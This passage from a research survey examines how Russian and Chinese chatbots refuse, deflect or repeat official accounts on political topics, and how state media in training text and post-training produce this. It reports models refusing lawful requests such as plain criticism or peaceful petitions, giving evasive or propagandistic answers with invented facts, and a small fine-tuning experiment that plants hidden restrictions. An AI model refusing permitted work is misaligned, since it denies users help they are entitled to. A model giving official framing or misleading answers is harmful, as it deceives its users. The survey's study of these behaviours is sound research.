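This result is compatible with the earlier 86% refusal rate, because Policy Genome asked mainly about blame and alleged crimes, while Russia Matters also asked who was winning and how the war might end. Yandex may also have changed Alice between the two audits. A score for "the war in Ukraine" depends heavily on which questions the auditor asks.

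### From silence to the official account

Yandex had already drawn criticism in Russia for its chatbot's refusal to answer political questions. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's presidential human rights council, complained that Yandex's assistant Alice and VK's Marusia would not answer questions about Bucha or the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk, two Ukrainian regions that Russia claims. *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (The Moscow Times, 2024) reports his surprise that ChatGPT "has answers". The Moscow Times also reports that former president Dmitry Medvedev called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" that same month for avoiding questions about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera and American laws on seizing Russian assets.

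Respublica quotes Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, as saying that "avoiding an answer is the best thing we can do right now", because a bad answer would probably get the product banned. Refusing to answer protected the company from prosecutors but annoyed officials who wanted its models to repeat their account of the war.

The evasions continued into 2025. That January, journalists at Holod Media put political questions in Russian to YandexGPT and DeepSeek, and Meduza's *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’* (2025) added GigaChat to the comparison. YandexGPT responded to questions about who had started the war and how the opposition politician Alexei Navalny died by replying that the internet had many sites on the subject and suggesting a search. GigaChat did not answer when asked what happened on 24 February 2022 or what kind of political regime Russia has.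 After repeated questions about Navalny, it told the user to try again in an hour. DeepSeek answered all of these questions and described Russia's regime as authoritarian or hybrid.

A year later, according to Samokhodskyi, Alice was telling Russian speakers that Ukraine had started the war and that the Bucha massacre was staged. This looks like the shift from refusal towards official framing that Yang and colleagues found in successive Qwen models. The evidence is weaker, because nobody asked the same set of questions at both dates, and the 2025 test used YandexGPT while Policy Genome tested Alice. But Fadeyev had complained that Alice refused to answer about Bucha, and in the 2026 audit it gave the Kremlin's account.

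Russian institutions have also begun to measure models' political answers. *SLAVA* (Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of social and political values that staff at RANEPA, the presidential academy that trains officials, developed with the Ivannikov Institute. The institute is also slated to examine sovereign and national models. According to Respublica, Alice came first in a RANEPA ranking of how closely models' answers match Russia's "national values". If so, RANEPA rewarded the same kind of answer that Policy Genome counted as propaganda.

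### Filters and trained behaviour

The evidence on refusals points mainly to filters. Alice deleted an answer the model had already written, and GigaChat used stock texts for almost every refusal in the study by Noels and colleagues. Particular words also seem to have triggered GigaChat's restrictions. It refused to tell Meduza what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. When Meduza described the "Tank Man" photograph instead, GigaChat explained that the army had used violence, that many civilians had died and that China censors the subject. It then refused to say how many people were killed. A model trained to avoid the whole subject would probably have been more consistent.

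T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* gives a practical reason for this design. Russia keeps adding people and organisations to its lists of "foreign agents" and "undesirable" institutions, and a developer can update a filter much faster than it can retrain a model. In the article's example, a user asks Alice about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel targeted in the campaign against "LGBT influence". Alice usually declines to answer, saying it knows too little, but indirect questions can get it to start discussing the book before the filter is triggered. So when a Russian model says it doesn't know enough to answer, as in some of the refusals that Noels and colleagues thought might be harmless, that reply may be a stock text.

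In a small experiment reported in *iva's shortform*, forum user iva ran the published weights of GigaChat 3 instead of using Sber's service. The user asked the model 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia, then asked a Qwen model 21 questions that are sensitive in China. Claude wrote the questions and judged the answers.

| Model and subject | Language | Refusals | Answers favouring the home state |
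|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 on Russia | English | 2 | 0 |
| GigaChat 3 on Russia | Russian | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3 on China | English | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen3 on China | Chinese | 2 | 19 |

GPT-4o also gave three answers in Russian that favoured Russia, so GigaChat's weights showed no more of this bias than an American model. When run outside its hosted service, GigaChat 3 answered most questions of the kind that the service had declined about a year earlier. The comparison uses different versions and questions, and nobody checked the judge, but the gap between GigaChat and Qwen is very large. Qwen's official framing is in its weights, whereas much of GigaChat's restriction seems to have been outside its weights.

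A filter that only blocks answers could not have produced Alice's claim in Russian that Bucha was staged. Yandex may have trained the model to give such answers or put instructions in its system prompt. The answers may also come from search results. Alice cited figures only a week old in the July test, so it was evidently drawing on current material, and in Russian it may find many pages that repeat the government's account. An outside tester cannot distinguish between these causes without the weights or the list of pages that Alice consulted.

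Both Chinese and Russian models refuse more often when a request concerns domestic politics. Liu and colleagues found this for Chinese models using requests that were otherwise identical. Findings on the effect of language are less consistent. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but Noels and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused most in Arabic, while GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most in Russian. In 2026, Alice refused in English and gave the official account in Russian. A model can therefore refuse less often in its home country's language while following the official account more closely in that language.

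### Chinese weights and Chinese restrictions

Several Russian products start from Qwen's weights and might have inherited Chinese restrictions. None of the audits above tested for this. Noels and colleagues used YandexGPT 4 Lite, which came before YandexGPT 5 Pro, the model that Kuteynikov and Popovets describe as built on Qwen. That account is disputed. According to Respublica, Sber's head, German Gref, said in July 2026 that Yandex had adapted its latest model from Qwen, and Yandex denied it.

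GigaChat gave Meduza stock refusals when asked about Tiananmen and about Xi Jinping's supposed resemblance to Winnie the Pooh. These refusals more likely come from Sber's own filter, which the company may have added to avoid offending a friendly government, than from a Chinese model. *GigaChat Family* (2025) reports that Sber trained the models from scratch, and it lists the languages of their web text as Russian, English, Kazakh, Uzbek, Portuguese and Arabic, with no Chinese. GigaChat also told Meduza that Taiwan's status is disputed, while DeepSeek, asked in Russian, called the island part of the People's Republic.

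The closest thing to a test of inheritance from a base model uses an American one, Google's Gemma 3. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared it with three versions that other developers had adapted for Russian or Ukrainian users. They asked the models, without system prompts, about ten wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. Saiga, the version adapted for Russian, rejected Russian disinformation most strongly, and a version adapted for Ukrainian resisted it least when questioned in Russian. Further training for Russian users therefore does not necessarily make a foreign model repeat the Kremlin's claims. It is still unknown how such training affects restrictions already present in a Chinese model.

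Researchers could test fairly easily whether Chinese weights shape a Russian adaptation's answers about China. *GigaChat Family* mentions RuadaptQwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a Russian adaptation of Qwen that anyone can download. Researchers could run it, the original Qwen and an open GigaChat model without any service filter, and put Pan and Xu's questions about China to all three in Russian. If the adaptation answered like Qwen but GigaChat did not, the Chinese weights would be the most likely cause of the adaptation's answers.

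## Experiments that change one detail of a request

Comparing models by country, as most of the audits did, mixes the effect of a state's rules with every other difference between the companies.

Liu and colleagues gave four Chinese and four American models 58 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as rigging an election or staging a coup, and 58 similarly harmful requests without political content, such as hacking. If political content in particular makes Chinese models more likely to refuse, their refusal rate should exceed the American models' by a wider margin on the political requests.

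| Models | Political requests refused | Other harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.8% | 100% |
| American | 64.7% | 94.3% |

The Chinese models led by 24.1 points on the political requests and 5.7 points on the others, a difference of 18.4 points. To test whether chance could explain this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the labels. Of the $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese", 17 produce a difference at least as large as the real one, so the result is not statistically significant (p = 17/70 = 0.243).

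The difference also depends on two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and is −0.9 points without them. GPT-5.5 refused more of the political requests than DeepSeek did. The Chinese models refused every non-political request, so their lead on those requests could not have been larger. This may make their lead on political requests look more distinctive than it is.

A better method is to give the same model two requests that differ in one detail. Economists test employers for discrimination in a similar way, by sending out identical CVs under different names. If Kimi helps with a petition in Ottawa but not with the same petition in Dalian, its general level of caution can't explain the difference.

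This method works only if the change is small. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to adapt sensitive Chinese themes to other countries, including France, Russia and the United States. Seven models, most of them Western, refused the Chinese and Russian versions most often and the American and French versions least often. But the language model wrote new prompts instead of changing only the place names, so differences in wording may have affected the results. The paper also concludes that refusals do not differ across countries, which is hard to reconcile with its own ranking.

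### What Chinese censors removed

Liu and colleagues tested a theory that comes from research on Chinese social media. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, compared two accounts of what the censors aim to remove: criticism of the state, its leaders and its policies, or anything that might help people act together outside the government's control, whether or not it criticises anyone. *Collective-action potential* is the degree to which a post or request helps people organise, as opposed to voicing an opinion.

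The researchers used software to download posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could remove them, and to check later which had disappeared. They then found 87 bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. During bursts about protests and other events with collective-action potential, the share of posts removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. It was 1 point lower during bursts about government policy and 4 points lower during bursts about other news.

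Whether a post attacked or defended the government had no measurable effect on whether censors removed it. They removed about 80% of both kinds of post about three events: the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in the city of Fuzhou. On three policy topics, including the one-child policy, they removed about 10% of both kinds. Censors left up a post that called a city government shameless and accused all its officials of keeping mistresses, but deleted one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's compensation for people who had lost their homes to demolition. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which had high removal rates all the time.

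This selectivity makes sense for an authoritarian government. Public criticism helps it identify corrupt or incompetent local officials, while people who have learned to organise could threaten its hold on power.

The 2013 study could observe only posts that websites had published, and many sites hold some posts for review before publishing them. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore wrote their own posts and randomly assigned them to accounts. According to PDEL's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, a project summary from the University of California San Diego, assistants opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and wrote 1,200 posts. The experiment supported the theory of collective action but limited it geographically, because censors left alone posts about collective action outside mainland China.

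It also found that two thirds of the sites used automated review, mostly keyword matching, and that this review was bad at identifying what the government wanted to suppress. Large numbers of human censors corrected its mistakes. Both studies describe the early 2010s, and the censors' priorities may have changed since then.

If developers have carried these priorities over into language models, the models should refuse requests about China more often than requests about other places, and requests to organise more often than requests to express an opinion. They should be just as likely to refuse a request to organise when it supports the government.

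### Twelve versions of one petition

Kimi's petition about campaign-finance rules was one of 18 topics in the experiment. Liu and colleagues wrote 12 versions of each, by varying three things. In the petition's case, these were:

- **Place.** The cities were Dalian and Xiamen in China, Ottawa and Calgary in Canada, or the invented towns of Millbrook and Dunmore.
- **Organising.** The user wanted to recruit residents to sign at the same time in both cities, or to draft an evidence-based brief alone, for publication in local newspapers.
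- **Stance.** The aim was to express opposition to the government's rules or support for them.

The other topics included strikes, boycotts, sit-ins, protests and public meetings. All the requests to organise specified that the activity would be peaceful and lawful. The full set contained

$$3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 18 = 216$$

political requests, all of nearly the same length. Liu and colleagues added 12 apolitical controls, in which the user wanted to organise something like a blood donation drive or a tree-planting day, or to write a guide to one alone.

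Ten models answered every request, each time in a new conversation and without an added system prompt. They were the eight Chinese and American models and two small open-weight ones, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Two AI reviewers classified the answers, and their labels closely matched human readers' labels on a sample of 480.

Changing only the place named in a request also changes the circumstances. China has no competitive national elections, so a request about its campaign-finance rules rests on a doubtful premise, and the organiser of a street protest there runs a much greater risk of arrest than one in Ottawa. A model might therefore hesitate because the request seems confused or because it could get the user into trouble. The experiment can show that the place affects a model's response, but not what the model associates with the place.

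### The effect of place

The table shows how often the models refused the political requests in English.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Changing the location in a request from a foreign democracy to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. The models treated invented towns almost like real foreign cities, so a place name alone doesn't explain the refusals.

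Refusal rates for requests about foreign democracies varied widely between companies. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, refused 61.1% of them, whereas DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen3.8 Max refused between 11% and 13%. All four refused at least 70% of the requests about China.

The American models showed a weaker version of the same effect, which Chinese law can't directly explain. They may have learned from ordinary text that organising in China is dangerous, or picked up the evasive way many Chinese sources discuss it.

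The 39-point difference between the Chinese effect of 62 points and the American effect of 23 cannot be attributed to Chinese rules alone. As in any comparison between countries, it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two groups of companies.

### Organising and opinion

Among the Chinese models, both organising and opposition to the government increased refusals. These figures average over the three kinds of place.

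| Stance | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

To find the effect of organising, Liu and colleagues compared the two columns:

$$\frac{(53.7 - 23.6) + (65.7 - 41.7)}{2} \approx 27 \text{ points}$$

Comparing the rows in the same way gives the effect of opposing the government:

$$\frac{(41.7 - 23.6) + (65.7 - 53.7)}{2} \approx 15 \text{ points}$$

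The 53.7% figure matters most for the theory because these users wanted to organise a peaceful event in support of government policy, and the Chinese models still refused more than half of their requests. If the refusals served only to protect the government from criticism, there would be little reason to refuse these requests. Some of them are odd, since few people go on strike to support a government's minimum-wage policy, but the models refused equally odd requests about foreign countries much less often.

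These results only partly match the older research. King and colleagues found that a post's stance had no measurable effect on whether censors removed it, but stance clearly affected which requests the Chinese models refused.

The effect of organising also does not appear in every Chinese model. It was 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but −2 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had the largest place effect of the four, at 79 points, and Doubao had the smallest, at 38. A company may have trained its model to avoid Chinese politics in general, or political organising in general, without combining the two as the theory predicts.

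The apolitical controls test whether the models refuse more requests that involve organising, even when the subject isn't political. Among the Chinese models, organising raised refusals by 8 percentage points for apolitical requests and 27 for political ones. The comparison is fragile because the 8 points represent only two answers out of 24. The 19-point gap was statistically significant when Liu and colleagues allowed for variation between topics (p = 0.037). It was no longer significant when they allowed for having tested only four Chinese models (p = 0.26), so another Chinese model could well behave differently.

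American models also refused requests about organising more often than requests about opinions, at 15.0% against 0.5%. They differed most clearly from the Chinese models on opinion requests, where the Chinese models refused about a third.

### The same requests in Chinese

Liu and colleagues then gave the four Chinese models the whole set of requests in Chinese. The effect of organising barely changed, at about 29 points. The effect of place shrank from 62 points to less than 20.

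Part of the reason is that the models withheld help differently in Chinese. Deflections and heavily qualified answers made up 2% of the political answers in English and 23% in Chinese. Some of these answers gave part of the requested help. The category excludes bare redirections to official channels, which Liu and colleagues counted as refusals. When they counted the deflections and qualified answers as failures to help, the effect of place in Chinese rose to 32 points, still only about half the English figure.

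The rest of the drop is harder to explain. Perhaps the models treat anyone who writes in Chinese as being in China, and so answer more cautiously about Ottawa too. This would fit Ozerov's suspicion that models use language to infer which country's perspective to adopt.

Deflection on this scale seems unusual. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that 90% were explicit and 10% implicit. In the Chinese-language experiment, deflections and qualified answers made up at least 23% of the answers that withheld some help, a minimum that assumes every other answer was an outright refusal. The comparison is rough because the studies define their categories differently.

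Strict refusal was not durable refusal, since the models that refused most often were not the hardest to persuade with a reworded request.

### Refusing opinions the models could recognise

The Chinese models refused 42% of requests in which the user wanted help researching and writing plain criticism, without involving anyone else. The rate for criticism of China was presumably higher, because this average includes foreign and fictional places. These refusals are broader than the censorship that King and colleagues described, since they block criticism that human censors would probably have left online.

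One possible reason is that the models can't tell an opinion from a call to action. In several topics, the user who wants to write alone asks for a "strike brief" or a "boycott brief", and a model that reacts to those words might mistake the request for an attempt to organise.

Liu and colleagues tested this by asking the four Chinese models, in Chinese, to classify each request by whether it would mobilise people, rather than carry it out. They used two wordings of the task for each request, which produced 1,824 classifications in all.

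DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi completed the task. They correctly labelled 617 of the 648 requests to express an opinion (95.2%) as non-mobilising. They recognised 647 of the 648 political requests to organise and made no mistakes on the apolitical controls.

Liu and colleagues describe the 95.2% as a result for criticism, but the 648 cases also include opinions that support the government. Half of them, 324, were critical. Even if all 31 mistakes concerned criticism, the models would still have been right in

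$$\frac{324 - 31}{324} \approx 90\%$$

of those cases. So these three models could usually recognise criticism as harmless by the standard of the theory, and they sometimes refused to help with it anyway.

To measure how often this happened, Liu and colleagues matched each model's labels with its earlier answers.

| Model | Requests the model labelled non-mobilising but had refused |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 35.1% |
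| Qwen3.8 Max | 17.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.9% |
| All three | 20.6% |

The labels come from the Chinese-language test and the refusals from the English one, so the exact rates may change when the researchers compare both in the same language. The figures also include supportive opinions, which partly explains why they are lower than 42%.

Most of the rest came from Doubao, which refused to classify 61 of the 72 cases that involved political organising in China, although it labelled the apolitical controls set in China without difficulty. The classification test therefore rules out a simple inability to tell the two kinds of request apart for three of the models, but not for Doubao. Doubao also refused more than the other Chinese models, and the published counts imply that it alone produced at least two fifths of their refusals of plain opinion.

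Another limit of the test is that a model able to classify a request when asked may not do so when it accepts or refuses the request. Its refusal could depend on something cruder, such as the combination of "Chinese government" and "opposition". These models could still draw the distinction even where their refusals did not follow it, which is what matters for separability.

### Three explanations that remain

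Legal caution is the explanation that best fits China's regulations, since the penalties and the official pass marks both give developers reason to leave a margin of safety. Public criticism gives the government information, but developers gain nothing from it. They also have no equivalent of the human censors who corrected keyword filters on social media, because a chatbot has to reply within seconds.

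However, ordinary safety training could also cause these refusals. Teaching a model to refuse incitement and extremism may lead it to refuse requests that only sound similar. Yadav and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, an American model, refused 63% of their politically sensitive prompts, more than any other model they tested, including Qwen. When they removed the concept of politics from the model's internal representation of the prompts, the rate fell to 15%. A model can evidently become sensitive to politics without Chinese regulation. But this effect alone would not easily explain why the Chinese models refused 86% of requests about China and 24% of the same requests about foreign democracies.

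The remaining possible explanation is the training text, which may contain many official statements about lawful channels in China and very few practical guides to organising a petition in Dalian. That could help explain the deflections in Chinese and the weaker place effect in American models. It is a less convincing explanation for outright refusals, since Kimi produced a petition plan for Canada that it could have adapted.

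These explanations may all be partly right. Liu and colleagues changed the requests but not the models' training, and each explanation could account for the same answers. Distinguishing between the explanations would require developers' records or tests of the same model at different stages of training.

Liu and colleagues also counted a request as refused when the provider's content review blocked it, as Alibaba's service sometimes did with Qwen. Those refusals may have come from a service filter rather than the model's weights.

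## Training data, model weights and filters as carriers of the restriction

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets whatever the model learned in training, including any restrictions, but not the provider's filter. Where a restriction is implemented therefore determines whether it remains in downloaded copies and how hard it is to change.

Pretraining text and post-training both shape a model's weights. Post-training reflects the developer's choices, while pretraining can pass on a government's account of events without anyone intending it, because many web pages repeat that account.

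### State media in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six studies to test the claim in their paper's title, *State media control influences large language models*. They first collected text that the Chinese state had written or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for copies of this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use.

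To detect copying, they compared sequences of five words. If one document contains $n_1$ different sequences, another contains $n_2$, and they share $s$, their similarity is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

provided that no sequence repeats within a document. Waight and colleagues counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two articles of equal length match if they share a fifth of their sequences. An article pasted whole into a longer page has $s = n_1$, so it still matches when it makes up only 4% of the page. This allows for the menus and advertisements around a typical web article.

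About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the average rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded all such sites would still keep most of the copies.

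*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted only pages from state media outlets' own websites in FineWeb, another family of open datasets. These pages made up 0.2% of the Chinese text and 1.0% of the Russian text. Russia's outlets contributed 8.3 million pages in English and 6.2 million in other languages, while China's contributed 2.4 million in English and 0.4 million in other languages.

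In the English data, the share of state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump, in late 2024, happened mainly because independent public broadcasters began blocking web crawlers. Classifying outlets by their 2022 status gives a somewhat smaller rise, from 33% to 82%. State media of all kinds still supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the change matters most for subjects that few other sources cover.

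Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so in their second study Waight and colleagues gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state-coordinated media and checked whether the models could finish them. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases word for word. They completed ordinary phrases from the Chinese web no more often, even though the researchers estimated that these were easier to predict. The models had therefore very probably seen the official text during training.

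### What the text does to a model

A text can be in a model's training data without shaping the model's opinions. The third study tested for this influence directly by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an American open-weight model that had been trained on little Chinese text. One version was trained on scripted state news, another on unscripted state-controlled news from the same dates and about the same topics, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web pages. Each version then received the same standard post-training in English.

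After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time when asked about China in Chinese. An unchanged model would score about 50%. The other two kinds of text also raised the score, but by less. After 64,000 articles, the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country when asked whether it is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on random web pages both answered that it is an autocracy.

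The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most valuable part of this experiment because it suggests that official wording has an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with Simplified Chinese, such as Japanese. But the 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. Commercial models are also trained on state media mixed with other text, whereas this one was trained on a concentrated set of it at the end of pretraining.

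The fourth and fifth studies again tested commercial models. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose that answer about half the time. When a language model was the judge, the figure was 84.0% for answers from GPT-4o and 88.2% for answers from Claude Opus, higher than for smaller models from the same companies. The pattern held for questions real users had typed into ChatGPT and Chinese question-and-answer sites.

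No Chinese law required OpenAI or Anthropic to do this, so state control of newspapers and websites evidently affects even models from developers the state doesn't regulate.

The sixth study asked models about the politics of 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language, in that language and in English. Where the press is less free, the models were more favourable to the government in the local language. Where it is freest, they showed little difference or were slightly more critical in the local language. If the cause were ordinary patriotism, with people everywhere writing more kindly about their own country in their own language, the models should also have been more favourable to governments such as Denmark's in the local language.

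This is still a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from Denmark in many other ways. Neither China nor Russia is among the 37 countries, so the study gives no direct estimate for Russian. In the fourth study, though, some models described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if they had learned the outlook of Chinese state media as well as its phrases.

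On the project's website, Waight and colleagues rerun the memorisation test, the language comparison and the 37-country study with newer models. They also disclose that two of them have financial interests in companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet. Those interests give them no obvious motive to show that American chatbots repeat Chinese propaganda.

State media can also affect a model's answers without the model being trained on it. Li and colleagues gave models articles to consult while answering questions about territorial disputes. When the articles came from one country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims, especially when the articles were in English and so meant for foreigners. A chatbot with web search may therefore repeat an official position that its weights do not contain.

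### What censors removed

A model trained on the text that remains after censorship may acquire what Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call "censorship bias" in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. They tested seven American models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, comparing answers in Simplified and Traditional characters. The two scripts let researchers ask the same question in the same words, which is not quite possible when translating into English.

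In one example, ChatGPT was asked to describe the Uyghur people. Its answer in Simplified characters covered their language, farming and festivals, and ended by mentioning "tense relations" with the Han majority. Its answer in Traditional characters described surveillance, mass detention and genocide.

Ahmed and colleagues used 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of 500 political prisoners, and 491 random nouns as a control. They asked about each subject ten times. They also trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu's censored encyclopedia from those in Chinese Wikipedia. It correctly sorted 91% of a separate set of articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

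By this measure, answers in Simplified characters resembled censored text significantly more often than answers in Traditional characters for four of the models: GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini and Llama 3.2. Llama also showed a significant difference on the random nouns, so its result may have little to do with censorship. For Anthropic's two models, the classifier instead flagged a substantial share of the Traditional answers and almost none of the Simplified ones.

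Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that all seven models show censorship bias seems too strong. They ran several tests on each model without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they counted a difference in refusals between Simplified and Traditional characters as evidence of bias regardless of which script had more. Most models refused more often in Traditional characters. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-4o and the two Gemini models. This evidence agrees with the findings of Waight and colleagues, but neither study can separate the effect of deleting criticism from the effect of adding praise, because both have happened on the Chinese internet.

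### DeepSeek R1 without DeepSeek's service

Chinese models learn from much of the same text, so they should inherit the same biases. To find what their developers added, researchers need to look at the weights without the provider's filter.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek R1, a model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On sensitive questions about China, the downloaded model usually skipped the reasoning and gave a ready-made reply. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory".

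Any model will refuse some questions about China for ordinary safety reasons. Naseh and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's models declined about 83% of an existing list of 1,156 sensitive prompts, because many asked for something harmful. They therefore kept only questions that three American models accepted and R1 did not, which left 10,030 in English. R1 gave a stock answer that favoured China to 97.3% of these questions and refused the other 2.7%.

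Those questions can't show how often R1 behaves this way, because the researchers selected them for that behaviour. For a fairer measure, they had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 refused or gave a stock answer to every question on 66 topics, and to at least two thirds of the questions on each of the others. The rate was lowest for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign, which the Party has criticised.

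Translating the original questions lowered the rate to 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Persian. Some of the drop was inevitable because the selection had fixed the English rate at 100%. The pattern still looks different from the bias in American models, which is strongest in Chinese and weak in English.

DeepSeek built R1 and its general-purpose model V3 on the same pretrained base, yet V3 gave stock answers or refusals to only 13.4% of the 10,030 questions. V3's rate was bound to be lower because the questions were chosen for R1's failures, but R1's results on the new questions make it unlikely that selection explains so large a gap. If both models learned from the same text, the difference must have arisen after pretraining. The fixed wording and the missing reasoning also suggest that it came from post-training.

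*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the base version of Qwen2.5 with the finished one. The researchers adjusted the base model until its internal signals matched those of the finished model on harmless text. The match also held on other subjects but failed on sensitive questions about China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such gap. Post-training therefore seems to have changed how Qwen handles these subjects in particular, although the comparison cannot show that anyone at Alibaba intended this.

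### How little training it takes

DeepSeek also released six small models "distilled" from R1, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples of R1's output. Naseh and colleagues found that none of the six gave restricted answers to more than 0.3% of the English questions. This gives little support to the claim in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* that R1's censorship passes to its distilled models. Perhaps the samples were mostly mathematics and programming, with almost no politics.

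Naseh and colleagues tested how many political samples it would take to make a model restrict its answers. They added restricted answers about Taiwan to 1,000 examples of ordinary reasoning and trained a small Qwen model on them. With ten such answers, the model gave restricted responses to 82% of new questions about Taiwan. With 30, less than 3% of the training set, the rate rose to 95.5%. Scores on tests of mathematics and science changed little and in no consistent direction.

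The training had side effects. The model also began to restrict sensitive subjects that the added examples hadn't mentioned, and it answered some questions in biology, chemistry and physics without reasoning first. The starting model was a finished Chinese one, so the ten answers may partly have reinforced an existing tendency.

### Models that recognise a subject and respond differently

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked whether models differ because some fail to detect sensitive questions. The study used nine open-weight models from four Chinese developers and one American developer. For each model, Frank trained a simple classifier, called a "probe", on the model's internal signals to separate 24 sensitive questions about China from 24 similar questions about other subjects.

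Every probe succeeded perfectly, but this means very little. In one of the models, the signals for each question form a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe needs a weight for each number such that the 48 questions come out on the correct sides:

$$Xw = y$$

Here $X$ has 48 rows, one for each question, and $w$ has 4,096 unknown entries. Because there are far more unknowns than equations, a solution almost always exists, whatever the labels in $y$. Probes also separated questions about food from questions about technology, and even separated questions that had been labeled at random.

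A harder test trained the probe on five subjects, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tried it on a sixth. Accuracy was about 50% with random labels, but between 94% and 100% with the real ones at the best layer in the eight models tested. One of the eight was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, so a model evidently learns to recognise politically sensitive questions about China without any Chinese requirement.

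The models differed greatly in what they did next. Human readers reviewed 128 answers in Chinese, 32 from each of four models, and could put an answer in more than one category.

| Model | Accurate | Official framing | Evasive | Refusal | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B distilled version | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
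| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

Qwen almost always gave the official account. The DeepSeek model usually did so but added more invented facts. GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, mostly answered truthfully and occasionally refused, while Microsoft's model gave evasive answers. Two readers agreed well on which answers were refusals or used official framing, but only moderately on which were evasive. The Chinese question set had just 16 entries, so the exact percentages could easily change with another set.

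The DeepSeek result seems to contradict the 0.3% that Naseh and colleagues found for distilled models, but they asked their questions in English and looked for R1's particular stock answers. DeepSeek also built this 7B version on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, so its official framing in Chinese may come from Qwen rather than R1.

Frank found that six of eight models answered factually in English but refused or adopted official framing in Chinese. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English questions, including hostile ones about Tiananmen, but refused some questions on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship in Chinese. Its refusals cannot be due to missing knowledge, because it gave the facts in English. The other two models, both from the newer Qwen3.5 series, used official framing in both languages.

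The change was small for some of the six models. GLM-4 refused three of the 16 Chinese questions and otherwise stayed neutral. Frank also used Gemini to score official framing. On another set of answers, Gemini flagged 43 as evasive, but a human reader agreed on only 14. The scores are more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring any one of them.

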